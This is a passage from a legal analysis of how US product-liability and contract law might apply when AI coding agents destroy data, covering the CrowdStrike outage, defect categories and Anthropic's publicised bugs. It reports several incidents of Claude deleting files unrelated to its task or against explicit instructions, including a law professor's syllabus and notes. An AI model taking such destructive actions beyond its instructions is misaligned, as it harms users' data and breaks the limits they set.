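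ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* (2025) reports that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe, of a Georgia state court, denied part of CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss on 16 May 2025. The claims that survived included gross negligence, which means a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have caught the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also cited a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong", as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* recounts. A claim for computer trespass survived too, based on the allegation that CrowdStrike had installed an unauthorised backdoor in Delta's systems.

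Press accounts differ on who won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says that Delta can pursue "much of its lawsuit", while Transportation Today's headline is *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Judge Ellerbe did not set aside the economic loss rule. Delta had argued that applying it would defeat the two companies' intentions, but she answered that both were sophisticated businesses that could have written their contract to avoid the rule.

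Even if Delta proves gross negligence, it may recover far less than $500 million. The companies' 2022 contract limits liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any award to be a few million dollars at most. The case moved into discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. As of 5 December 2026, no settlement or later ruling on the claims appears to have been reported.

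A coding agent's user could use both of the surviving theories, gross negligence and trespass. A vendor that released a new cleanup routine without running it once could face a gross negligence claim much like Delta's. Gross negligence would be harder to prove if the harm came from a model's misjudgment and the vendor had tested the model extensively. The trespass theory fits an undisclosed background process better, because the user may never have given permission for it. But the CDK ruling shows that another state's economic loss rule can bar even a gross negligence claim.

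### What the vendor's terms can take away

A user with no tort claim has to rely on the contract, which the vendor normally writes. Software contracts commonly disclaim warranties, exclude certain kinds of damages and cap the rest. So far, courts have interpreted these clauses only in contracts for older software and IT services, but a coding agent's vendor can use the same ones. Recovery depends partly on the exact wording of the version that the user accepted.

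A warranty disclaimer removes promises about quality. In *Hou-Tex, Inc. v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), a case in the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals, the software licence supplied the program "as is" and disclaimed warranties of any kind. The Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every state has adopted, limits how a seller can disclaim the basic warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use. A written disclaimer of that warranty must be conspicuous and must normally mention "merchantability". Courts have applied this law to some software, but they may refuse to apply it to a contract mainly for services.

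An exclusion of consequential damages often costs the user more. Direct damages reflect the value of what the vendor promised, and consequential damages cover the further losses from its failure. In the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Mentis Sciences, Inc. v. Pittsburgh Networks, LLC* (2020), an engineering firm paid an IT company $15,864 a year for services that included backing up its data. A server component malfunctioned, and the firm permanently lost data because the IT company had not backed it up properly. The firm estimated its lost business and the cost of recreating the data in the millions of dollars.

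The court classified all of those losses as consequential damages, which the contract excluded, "including but not limited to loss of data". The firm received $40,000 in direct damages. Its negligence claim failed because the duty to make backups came only from the contract. If the losses from a backup company's failure to keep backups are consequential, a coding agent's user can expect a court to treat the loss of a deleted database the same way.

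In *Calvary*, the judge let the negligence claims continue but held that a clause in the consultant's terms "seriously restricts" the damages available in contract and perhaps in tort. A plaintiff who persuades a court that data is property may therefore win the right to sue but recover little money.

A vendor's contract could also make the user responsible for everything the agent does under the user's account. That clause would help the vendor resist the user's own claim. If it included an indemnity, the user would have to reimburse the vendor for claims brought by other people. Those people could still sue the vendor, because they never agreed to the clause.

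### When the terms bind

Terms bind a user who had reasonable notice of them and agreed, usually by signing or by clicking a button. An employee with authority to accept terms can bind the company to them. Evidence of agreement is much weaker if the terms were only linked at the bottom of a web page and users didn't have to open them. In *Calvary*, the judge postponed ruling on the storage company's customer agreement until the parties had litigated whether a contract existed and was enforceable.

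Courts may refuse to enforce even terms that a user accepted. The Uniform Commercial Code lets sellers exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, roughly meaning that one side had no real choice and the result is grossly unfair. The code presumes that an exclusion is unconscionable when consumer goods injure a person, but not when the loss is commercial. In the IBM case, the appeals court enforced an exclusion between the trucking company and the reseller of the computer system because both were experienced businesses. A seller can also lose the protection of a limited remedy by not providing that remedy. White had promised only to repair or replace parts, and the California Supreme Court held it liable for more after repeated repairs failed. Many states also refuse to enforce these clauses against claims of gross negligence, which gives a plaintiff like Delta another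 reason to plead it.

People who never accepted the terms are generally not bound by them, but the economic loss rule can still defeat their claims, as it did in *Hou-Tex*. An oil company hired a geological contractor, which used Landmark's mapping software to help choose a drilling site. A bug misplaced the well by 1,150 feet in one direction and 650 feet in another, and the well was dry. Landmark had known about the bug for months and had sent a corrected version to only some of its clients.

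The oil company lost even though it had no contract with Landmark. Its negligence claim failed because the only harm was the cost of drilling. The court also rejected its warranty claims, holding that someone who relies on a seller's express warranty without a contract must also accept the warranty's disclaimers. A company's customers would face the same problem if a coding agent took down a service they depended on. Health care workers sued a software company in negligence after, they said, they went unpaid during an outage of its Kronos payroll system. A federal judge in Massachusetts held that the economic loss rule barred the claim, according to *Dismissal Partially Granted In Class Row With Software Company Over Cloud Outage* (Mealey's, 2025).

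Recovery is different when someone is physically hurt. Suppose a coding agent changes the software that controls a warehouse lift, and the lift falls on a visitor. The visitor can recover lost wages under section 21 because they result from an injury. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a seller's disclaimers do not defeat an otherwise valid product claim for harm to persons, so the vendor's terms would not block the visitor's claim even if the visitor had accepted them.

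The table covers claims under American law in which the claimant can prove a defect or carelessness. The European Union's 2024 Directive has its own rules on lost data.

| Claimant | Tort claim against the agent's maker | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist whose files the agent deleted | The files' value, if the court treats them as separate property; usually nothing for sentimental value | Direct damages, such as a refund, up to any valid cap |
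| Company whose database the agent deleted | Restoration costs and resulting lost sales, if the data counts as separate property and no valid clause excludes them; usually nothing for downtime alone | Direct damages up to any valid cap; lost data and profits only if the terms allow them |
| The company's customers | Usually nothing for lost service; possibly the value of their own deleted files | Usually none against the maker; possibly a claim against the company under their contract with it |
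| Injured bystander | Medical costs, lost earnings, pain and suffering, and damage to other property | None |

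## Manufacturing defects and software bugs

A developer whose loss is recoverable in tort still has to prove that the coding agent was defective. Proving a manufacturing defect helps the developer most, because it is the only kind of defect that carries fully strict liability. Courts developed this category for factory faults, such as a cracked bottle, that affect one unit and not the rest. A scaffold bug resembles a manufacturing defect in that it makes the program do something its programmers did not want, but it is harder to fit into the category because it is usually in every copy.

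### What the maker meant to produce

Under section 2(a) of the Restatement (Third), which CALI reprints, a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. The departure must exist when the maker sells or distributes the product. The court compares the product with the maker's own design, not with what a more sensible maker would have designed. In *Ledesma*, the pickup truck case, the Texas court also required the departure to make the product unreasonably dangerous, so a misspelled word in a software menu would not count.

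Manufacturers are liable for manufacturing defects even when they have taken care, because any production line turns out some bad units, however good the inspections are. The manufacturer knows this and can build the cost into its prices, while the buyer can't see a flaw such as a crack in a bottle. According to Open Casebook, some judges became dissatisfied with negligence as mass production grew, and Traynor proposed strict liability in a separate opinion in *Escola*, a 1944 case about an exploding bottle.

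Turner and Richardson (1999), in *Software defect classes and no-fault liability*, point out that American law makes it especially hard to sue over the design of drugs and medical devices, in order to encourage innovation. Manufacturers are still strictly liable for manufacturing defects in these products, such as a badly made pill.

Turner and Richardson think a programmer's slip shares the features of a manufacturing defect. Nobody intended it, better planning would not have prevented it, and it stays hidden until something goes wrong, so the user can't guard against it. Almost every large program has a few such slips. The analogy is weaker when it comes to predicting harm. A bottler can estimate how many customers a year will get a cracked bottle, but a bug in every copy of a program may hurt nobody for years and then thousands of people in a morning, so its cost is much harder to estimate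 in advance.

### A bug in every copy

Courts mainly determine what a maker intended by reading its design specifications or by comparing the faulty unit with normal ones, a method that Traynor called "deviation from the norm". The comparison doesn't work for most software because a programmer's error in the source code is in every copy made from it, so there is no normal unit. Turner and Richardson call this shared defect a "generic manufacturing defect" and regard it as a new class.

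Courts would have to identify manufacturing defects by comparing the code with its specifications, but software specifications are often incomplete, ambiguous or out of date. Programmers also make design decisions while they write code, and many of those decisions never reach a design document. Unlike an assembly-line worker, who can't choose to build a different product, a programmer has nearly as much freedom as the designer. Turner and Richardson concluded that no reliable method could separate manufacturing defects from design defects in code. They also noted that companies would have a perverse incentive to write vague specifications, because code can't depart from a specification that is vague enough.

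One objection to judging all software by negligence, including software that controls dangerous machines, is that a manufacturer could then escape strict liability for careless mistakes by replacing mechanical parts with code.

The Eleventh Circuit's *Harduvel v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1989) shows how a court might treat a flaw found in every copy of a product. An Air Force captain died when his F-16 hit a mountain in South Korea. His widow blamed electrical wires rubbing against each other, and a jury found defects in both design and manufacture and awarded $3.1 million. The appeals court reversed. It held that her evidence described a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect, because having many wires packed closely together was typical of the F-16.

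In *Harduvel*, the court distinguished one-off faults from faults "occurring throughout an entire line of products". It then restated the distinction as one between an unintended configuration and an intended configuration with unwanted results. The two versions give the same answer for aircraft wiring but not for a software bug. If a programmer types "greater than" where the design calls for "less than", the configuration is unintended but present in every copy. *Harduvel* can therefore support either side. It is also a weak precedent for a suit between a developer and a software company, because the court was applying federal law on the immunity of military contractors.

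Plaintiffs in software cases have mostly alleged design defects. *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration*, a 2013 federal ruling under Georgia law, concerned a Camry that allegedly sped up while its driver was braking. The plaintiff's experts testified that the car's code was so complex that it led to bugs, and that bugs could corrupt its memory. They could not identify the bug responsible, partly because the software kept no record of its failures. The judge let a jury decide whether the design was defective. The plaintiff had dropped the manufacturing claim, so the judge never considered whether a bug could support one.

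The Florida lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash had a similar result. An expert testified that the Tesla had malfunctioned because it detected obstacles but neither braked nor warned the driver, contrary to the owner's manual. The plaintiffs used this testimony to argue that the design was defective (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, June 2025 order). The judge rejected their separate manufacturing claim but let the design claim go to trial (Fortune, 2025).

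### Three readings of "intended design"

Whether a bug in a coding agent is a manufacturing defect depends largely on what a court takes the agent's intended design to be. A court could treat the shipped code as the intended design, because the company reviewed, approved and released it. A program that runs exactly as written would then have no manufacturing defect, and a defect would arise only if something went wrong between the source code and the running program. Turner and Richardson cite a software researcher who held that the only manufacturing in software is copying it and compiling it (translating it into instructions that a machine can run).

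The intended design could also be the purpose the code was written to serve. If a cleanup routine was supposed to delete one temporary folder but deletes the folder that contains it, the code departs from that design, even though every customer has the same code. This reading fits section 2(a) better, because the section refers to intention and not to other copies.

Neither reading works well for the model, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Training produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A court could treat the released weights as the intended design. The model would then have a manufacturing defect only if the computers running it failed to produce the output those weights should give.

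Anthropic has given two unusually detailed accounts of its own mistakes, which can be used to test these readings. The complaints behind them were about poor answers, not destroyed data, so neither episode is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

### Faulty servers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of erratic answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation, published that September. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The share of users with at least one misrouted request was probably higher, because most people send more than one.

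The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third was a hidden compiler bug. The compiler mistranslated a step in choosing the next word, which affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

These faults are the closest recent example in AI of a classic manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle. Some customers got what Anthropic meant to supply and others, using the same model on the same day, did not. The deviation-from-the-norm test can be applied here because there were normal answers to compare with. Anthropic also said that it has "strict equivalence standards" for the three kinds of hardware that run its models. That is something like a specification, and a plaintiff would quote it as the intended design. One programmer complained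 on Hacker News, a discussion site, that Anthropic seemed to have no proper automated test for the compiler bug. Lawyers would argue about that at length in a negligence case, but it is irrelevant under section 2(a).

Timing is a harder problem for the plaintiff. If a customer had subscribed in June, Anthropic could argue that the product was sound when it sold the subscription, and that the August faults were failures in running a service. The customer would reply that a company distributes a hosted model again every time the model answers a request. Section 2 does not settle the question because it was written for goods that the seller delivers once.

 

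### Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about it to three changes in the software around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) notes that the model's weights were unaffected.

One of the changes, which Anthropic shipped on 26 March, contained a bug. The scaffold normally resends the model's earlier reasoning with each request, so that the reasons for past edits remain available. This takes little computation while a stored copy of the conversation exists, but the copy expires when the user is away. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Users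 noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. A bug like this could do more harm if, for example, an agent worked out that a folder held the only copy of some customer records, lost that reasoning a turn later, and deleted the folder to save space.

A plaintiff could easily identify the intended design, because Anthropic wrote in its post that "the design should have been simple", described it, and added that the implementation had a bug. That is very close to the wording of section 2(a). The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff, and engineers then needed more than a week to find the cause. These facts would help Anthropic defend against a negligence claim but not a manufacturing defect claim.

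But every copy of the affected versions had the flaw. Sessions that never sat idle worked properly, but any of them would have failed the same way if left idle for an hour. A judge who treats product-wide flaws as design flaws would reject the manufacturing claim, regardless of what Anthropic had meant the code to do.

The other two changes were deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting the wait was sometimes so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting gave slightly weaker results and much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change and reversed it on 7 April, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". The trade-off was a design decision, even if a bad one, and the product matched the design.

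The same goes for an instruction added to the system prompt on 16 April, which limited the model to 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. According to InfoQ, one Reddit user found it still in the prompt afterwards. If so, the instruction was a design choice until Anthropic decided to remove it, and arguably a manufacturing defect after that.

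### One bad command from a sound model

Suppose the servers run the weights correctly and the scaffold works as written, but the model still outputs a command that deletes the live database instead of the test copy.

A lawyer could still argue that a harmful run is a manufacturing defect because it deviates from the norm. If the same request runs a thousand times and 999 runs are harmless, the run that deleted the database resembles the one cracked bottle in a batch. But the maker builds this variation in, usually by having the software choose partly at random among likely next words, so the harmful run doesn't depart from the design. In the language of *Harduvel*, it came from an intended configuration with an unwanted result. Herbosch likewise concludes that errors arising from the inherent imperfection of AI are not manufacturing defects under current law.

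The lawyer could also define the agent's purpose as doing what the user wants without causing damage. The deletion would then depart from that purpose, but so would every harm that any product causes, and the separate rule for design defects would have nothing to cover. The purpose has to be narrower, such as "clear the old reasoning once".

The table sets out whether each event would be a manufacturing defect on each reading.

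| Event | Design is the code as shipped | Design is the code's specific purpose | Design is the weights as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler mistranslates a step (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong setting corrupts output (2025) | Only if settings are not part of the code | Yes | Yes |
| Requests go to the wrong servers (2025) | Only if routing rules are not part of the code | Yes | Unclear, since those servers may have run the weights correctly |
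| Reasoning cleared every turn (2026) | No | Yes | No |
| Lower default effort (2026) | No | No | No |
| One bad command from sound weights | No | No | No |

### Herbosch on training data

Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would extend the category to some of the model's bad decisions. He argues on economic grounds that developers should generally be strictly liable for harm their agents cause, except where a user knowingly and voluntarily took the risk or where society at large gets much of the benefit. Current law instead judges most AI errors as design defects, under a reasonableness standard, and often leaves the victim with the loss. His argument is a reason to want strict liability, but it doesn't show that section 2(a) already provides it.

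The next step is to define the product. Under a broad definition, an AI product includes the process that trained it, so choosing the data is part of designing it. Under a narrow definition, the product is only the finished weights and the calculations performed with them. Herbosch accepts that the better definition may depend on the facts, such as whether the developer or the customer did most of the training. The broad definition seems more natural for a coding model, because a developer that adds a million examples of database work to the training data is deciding what sort of model to build.

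If a court accepts the narrow definition, training data resembles a component or raw material. A car made with bad steel has a manufacturing defect, so a model made with bad data should have one too. The maker's care is no defence to a manufacturing defect claim, so the developer would be liable however carefully it had collected the data.

The argument is weakest in its comparison with steel. Steel is bad if it falls short of the grade the carmaker ordered, but there is no such benchmark for "inadequate" data. Herbosch's examples of poor training include too little data and high-quality data that reflects social biases. Deciding how much data is enough means weighing cost against benefit, which brings back the reasonableness standard he hoped to avoid. Also, if the weights are the design, a model running on them matches its design perfectly. The plaintiff would have to compare them with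 the weights that better data would have produced, which nobody has.

A plaintiff would also struggle to show that a particular deletion came from the training data, since Herbosch concedes that even a well-trained agent sometimes makes harmful errors. He acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way.

A more modest version of the argument works. Suppose a developer's written standard excludes examples in which an agent deletes files to make a test pass, but a faulty filter lets thousands of them through. The data fails to meet the developer's specification, as substandard steel would fail a manufacturer's. The plaintiff would still have to connect those examples to the deletion, but could at least point to a departure from the developer's standard.

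### Which bugs qualify, and what the claimant gains

The safest manufacturing defect claims involve faults that reach some customers and not others, such as a corrupted download, a miscompiled build or a misconfigured server. Courts can treat these much as they treat defective bottles, if they accept that the agent is a product and that the fault existed when the maker distributed it.

A claimant can argue that a coding error present in every copy of a product is a manufacturing defect. The claim is most likely to succeed when a document written before the accident, such as a design note, test description or user manual, specifies what the code should do and the code does something else. A court that reads section 2(a) literally should accept such a claim, but courts have a strong habit of treating flaws in every copy as design defects, and none has yet ruled on the question for a coding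 agent.

Many things that developers call bugs won't qualify as manufacturing defects. If a scaffold deletes a production database without asking for confirmation because nobody thought to add that step, the product didn't depart from the maker's plan, so the complaint is about its design.

If a claimant can show a manufacturing defect, the maker can't defend itself by pointing to its reviews and tests or by arguing that the tool's usefulness outweighs the danger. The claimant also doesn't have to prove that a safer alternative design existed.

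The claimant still has to identify the departure and connect it to the loss, which normally takes an expert and access to the maker's code and documents. Insurance Journal (2026) reports on a driver who blamed a crash on a touchscreen malfunction in a 2021 Tesla. She offered no expert testimony, and a federal judge in New York dismissed all her claims, including the manufacturing claim. In most states a court may sometimes infer a defect from the malfunction itself, but the claimant normally has to rule out other causes, and a user whose only evidence is a deleted database would struggle to do that.

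A manufacturing claim may have little advantage over a design claim when the bug is crude, because the safer alternative is the same program without the bug. Turner and Richardson observe that a plaintiff can always recast a manufacturing defect as a design defect, since a good design should anticipate mistakes in production. A sensible plaintiff would plead both. The manufacturing claim matters most when the maker did nearly everything right, as with a caching bug that got past every reviewer and test.

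## Design defects judged by what users expect

When a coding agent works as designed but deletes the wrong files, the user has to argue that the design itself is defective. The consumer-expectations test suits users who have lost data because they don't have to prove which part of the agent failed or how the maker could have built it better. California's highest court adopted the test in 1978 and restricted it in 1994, and much of the argument over coding agents would be about that restriction.

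### The loader and the Camaro

Judging a product by what users expect began as a limit on liability. Under a comment on section 402A, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than a buyer with "the ordinary knowledge common to the community" would expect. The drafters wanted to make clear that sugar, butter and liquor are not defective just because they carry well-known health risks.

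In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California turned this limit into a minimum standard. Ray Barker had received only limited instruction when he filled in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a tall forklift. He was raising lumber on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and a falling piece of lumber struck him. The manufacturer blamed his inexperience, and the jury found for the manufacturer by 10 votes to 2.

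The court reversed the verdict because the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. It held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product did not perform "as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The plaintiff can also win if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits, which calls for very different evidence. The court traced the expectations test to warranty law, under which a maker that puts a product on the market implies that the product will do its job safely. Under this test, plaintiffs can often rely on circumstantial evidence, even when nobody can identify the specific defect.

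In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), a skidding Datsun hit Terri Soule's Camaro. The left front wheel collapsed and drove the floor up towards her feet, breaking both her ankles. The Supreme Court of California upheld her $1.65 million award but said that the jury should not have used the consumer-expectations test, because an ordinary driver has "no idea" how a wheel bracket should behave in a collision at a particular speed and angle. Jurors may apply the test only when they can tell from everyday experience that a design fell below users' minimum assumptions about safety. The court's examples were cars that explode while idling at stoplights or lose their brakes as they leave the dealership. In such cases, the maker cannot defend itself with expert evidence about the design's benefits.

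NoticeRegistry's *Harcourt v. Tesla* reprints a 2026 ruling that shows how narrow the test has become. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in her four-day-old Tesla with the door open, and her two-year-old son climbed in and drove it into her. She relied only on the consumer expectations test, and a California appeals court held that it did not apply. The judges found that earlier decisions had applied the test in two situations, one involving a common safety device in a common setting, such as a grab bar near a bus seat, and the other an extreme malfunction. They accepted that people may well expect a toddler to be unable to drive a car. But nearly every injury is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, every product that hurt someone would be defective.

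A coding agent's user should therefore point to a missing safety device as well as an unwelcome surprise. The best candidate is the trash folder, where personal computers have long kept deleted files so that people can restore them. An agent that deletes files by running a command usually bypasses this folder. Like the missing grab bar, this is a defect jurors can understand without an engineer's help. A complaint about how the scaffold shortened a long conversation is more like the one about the Camaro's bracket, because jurors would need an engineer to explain it.

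### Who the ordinary user is

Jurors have to imagine a reasonable user of the product, who may be quite unlike the plaintiff. For a specialised product, a footnote in *Soule* suggests looking at the people who actually use it and letting experts testify about what those people expect. If an agent runs in a terminal and is sold mainly to software companies, its ordinary users are professionals, whereas the ordinary user of a desktop app for office work could be almost anyone, even if the app uses the same model. If a beginner buys the professional tool, the court may still judge the claim by what professionals expect.

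Users of coding agents differ greatly in how well they understand the risks. A professional knows that a delete command is usually permanent, keeps copies of important work and limits what the agent can access. A beginner may have granted every permission because the agent kept prompting for them, and a non-programmer may not realise that the agent runs commands at all.

A user's inexperience alone doesn't defeat a claim, because *Barker* covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and a vendor that sells to beginners can foresee their mistakes. Under *Harcourt*, a sufficiently unusual misuse falls outside the test, but giving an agent access to a whole disk is hardly unusual.

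Marketing also affects what users expect. In *USA Trends and Developments*, BakerHostetler lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) imagine a company that sells an AI decision tool to small businesses. Its terms describe the output as informational only, but because customers prefer clear, directive answers, the company has chosen those over heavy disclaimers. When a customer relies on a bad answer, the complaint resembles one for a design defect and begins with the claim that the company marketed the tool as dependable. A vendor that advertises its coding agent's guardrails risks the same kind of complaint. If the vendor advertises that the agent will ask before deleting anything, users will expect it to ask, and a jury can understand that expectation without an expert.

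Guardrails can also help the vendor. The Tesla in *Harcourt* had safety features that most cars lack, including an optional PIN that the mother had never heard of. The judges thought these features made it harder to say what ordinary drivers expect of such a car. So advertising a guardrail probably raises users' expectations, but a guardrail described only in a manual may just make the product look complicated.

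### Whether everyone knows that models make mistakes

A vendor's obvious reply is that users expect errors from AI, just as they expect health risks from liquor. It could cite a case described in *Soule*, in which a woman lost under the consumer-expectations test. She said she had believed that her breast implants would last a lifetime, but her own surgeon and a defence expert testified that failures were to be expected. A vendor could similarly call developers to testify that they expect agents to do something destructive occasionally.

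Developers have a good answer to a complaint about buggy code, which is that users expect bugs. But this answer works only when users know about the particular kind of danger involved. Everyone knows that cars crash, yet a jury can still find a car defective if it explodes at a stoplight. Similarly, users who know that a model may get a date wrong don't therefore expect it to delete a folder unrelated to the task.

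Under California law, a product can also be defective despite its bad reputation. *Barker* cites a power mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could see, which a jury could still find defective. But a plaintiff with low expectations wins such a case by showing that the dangers outweighed the benefits. In a state that relied on consumer expectations alone, common knowledge of the danger could end the design claim.

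Public knowledge of what coding agents can do is changing quickly. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported a loss by a developer who plainly knew that agents can delete files, though the developer may still have expected the safeguards to work. Each widely reported deletion makes it a little harder for later users to argue that nobody expects such a loss.

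### William Baude's syllabus

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 the University of Chicago law professor William Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, it deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude sent a message listing the deleted files before Baude had noticed the loss, and asked whether he could restore them through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. Claude had also failed to renumber the pages.

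Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files, and publicised the episode as a warning. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes another message, in which Claude attributed the deletion to "my own carelessness". This message would add little to a lawsuit, because models readily produce apologies to angry users and the consumer-expectations test doesn't depend on carelessness.

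Neither the model nor the interface Baude used is public. Cross notes that the cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools or permissions that were too broad. A manufacturing-defect claim could make little progress without identifying which it was. Under the consumer-expectations test, a jury could start from what happened without first establishing the cause.

Because Baude got his files back, his own claim would be worth a few hours of work at most. Suppose instead that he had no other copy, and that a court accepted the agent as a product and the files as separate property. Baude is a law professor and the task was clerical, so he most resembles a non-programmer, the kind of user with the strongest claim of the three. He did not misuse the agent, and the deleted syllabus had nothing to do with page numbers in old notes. *Soule* quotes an earlier ruling about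 a loading-dock plate that flew apart hours after a forklift hit it. According to that ruling, a juror who knew nothing about such plates might still think, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." Jurors don't need to know how an agent selects files to judge the syllabus's deletion, though the vendor would object that they have no idea how it does so.

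A beginner who lost unrelated files in the same way would have nearly as strong a claim. The claim would be weaker if the files belonged to the project the agent was reorganising, because reorganising a project normally involves deleting files.

A professional would probably have to argue about risks and benefits instead of user expectations. Some experts would testify that no competent developer expects an agent to touch unrelated files, and others would testify that developers isolate agents because they sometimes do. An explicit instruction to the agent would help the professional's case. Cross describes a developer who told Claude Code in September to modify only a copy and leave the original alone, after which it reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the real files. Nobody has independently verified that account.

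For all three users, a court might also doubt that people have "minimum safety assumptions" about their documents, since *Barker*, *Soule* and *Harcourt* all concerned bodily injury. Strict liability covers damage to property, so this doubt shouldn't be decisive, but a vendor would certainly raise it.

### Inferring a defect from the event

Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) gives another option to a user who cannot say what went wrong. Under what lawyers call the malfunction theory, a jury may infer that a defect caused the harm without proof of a specific defect. The event must be "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect", and it must not have resulted solely from causes other than a defect that existed at the time of sale.

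States treat section 3 of the Restatement (Third) differently. The New Jersey Supreme Court adopted it in *Myrlak v. Port Auth. of NY and NJ* (1999). In Texas, Justice Hecht wrote separately in *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway* that it does not accurately restate that state's law. Pennsylvania courts have declined to adopt the Restatement (Third) but allow a similar inference under their own precedents.

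In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026), the Third Circuit predicted that Virgin Islands law would not let a plaintiff use section 3 when the suspect part is still available to inspect, a condition that matters for software. Millentine Coates said that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off for no reason in 2016 and made her crash. Her expert wanted to take apart the module that controlled them, which was still available, but nobody did. The court therefore refused to let her use section 3, and added that her evidence was too weak in any case. It conceded that other courts disagree about the condition.

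A coding agent may no longer be available after it deletes a database. The scaffold may still be on the user's laptop, but the model is usually on the vendor's servers, and the vendor may have replaced it since. A user would rely on one of the rulings that *Coates* follows, which also allows the inference when the product is "inaccessible". The vendor would reply that the user can demand the vendor's records in the lawsuit. A user should save the agent's logs and ask for the vendor's early, since Coates weakened her position by not having her own expert do an inspection.

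Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) describes another obstacle. A court rejected the malfunction theory because the failure was a known risk of the product. If sound products sometimes fail the same way, the failure is poor evidence of a defect.

The model in the earlier example does its job safely 999 times in 1,000 and deletes the wrong folder once. A jury would have to infer a design defect, because the bad run is not a manufacturing defect. The vendor would argue that such deletions ordinarily happen without any defect, and the user would argue that a model with this failure rate has a defective design in all 1,000 runs. Section 3 can't settle that dispute, because applying it requires first deciding how safe a non-defective agent should be.

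### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would get that prior view from consumers. His views may be unusually influential because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. He summarises his July 2026 article, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, in The ALI Adviser.

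Geistfeld starts from the Restatement (Third), under which a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker manifestly intended. This test suits an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If the airbag meets those specifications, it has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. He argues that AI developers typically write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash", so the intended result is safety itself. Every accident the measure was meant to prevent then counts as a malfunction and triggers strict liability, however careful the design. He calls this a perfection tax on safety measures.

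He proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A, in which tort law imposes a warranty that a product will not malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. Adequately warned consumers don't expect zero risk, so an accident alone would not prove a malfunction.

To see how the tax could work, suppose, with invented numbers, that one vendor's agent deletes the wrong folder in 10 of every 1,000 runs. A rival states that its model should never delete anything outside the task, and its training reduces these deletions to 1 in 1,000 runs. The rival is strictly liable for that deletion because it departs from the stated goal. The first vendor stated no such goal, so its users have to prove a design defect. The safer company is therefore in the worse legal position. Geistfeld's approach would hold both vendors to the expectations of adequately warned users,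 which is a clear improvement.

The problem is less serious if courts read stated goals sensibly. It arises mainly with goals that a developer trains into a model or writes in its instructions, and a court could read those as aims to reduce harm. A rule in the scaffold that blocks deletions outside one folder, by contrast, is ordinary code, and if a bug lets a deletion through, holding the vendor strictly liable seems right.

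The harder question for Geistfeld is what an adequately warned user expects of the model that succeeds 999 times in 1,000. A developer who gives it 50 tasks a day reaches 1,000 tasks in 20 working days. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one wrong deletion in that month is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Someone who gives it one task a week would take about 19 years to reach 1,000. Neither user could estimate their risk from a notice that "AI can make mistakes." The developer might well accept a wrong line of code every month, but few would knowingly accept a wrong deletion that often. Unless the vendor disclosed something close to the real rate, the deletion would frustrate the developer's expectations despite the 99.9% success rate.

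### A careful programmer or another agent

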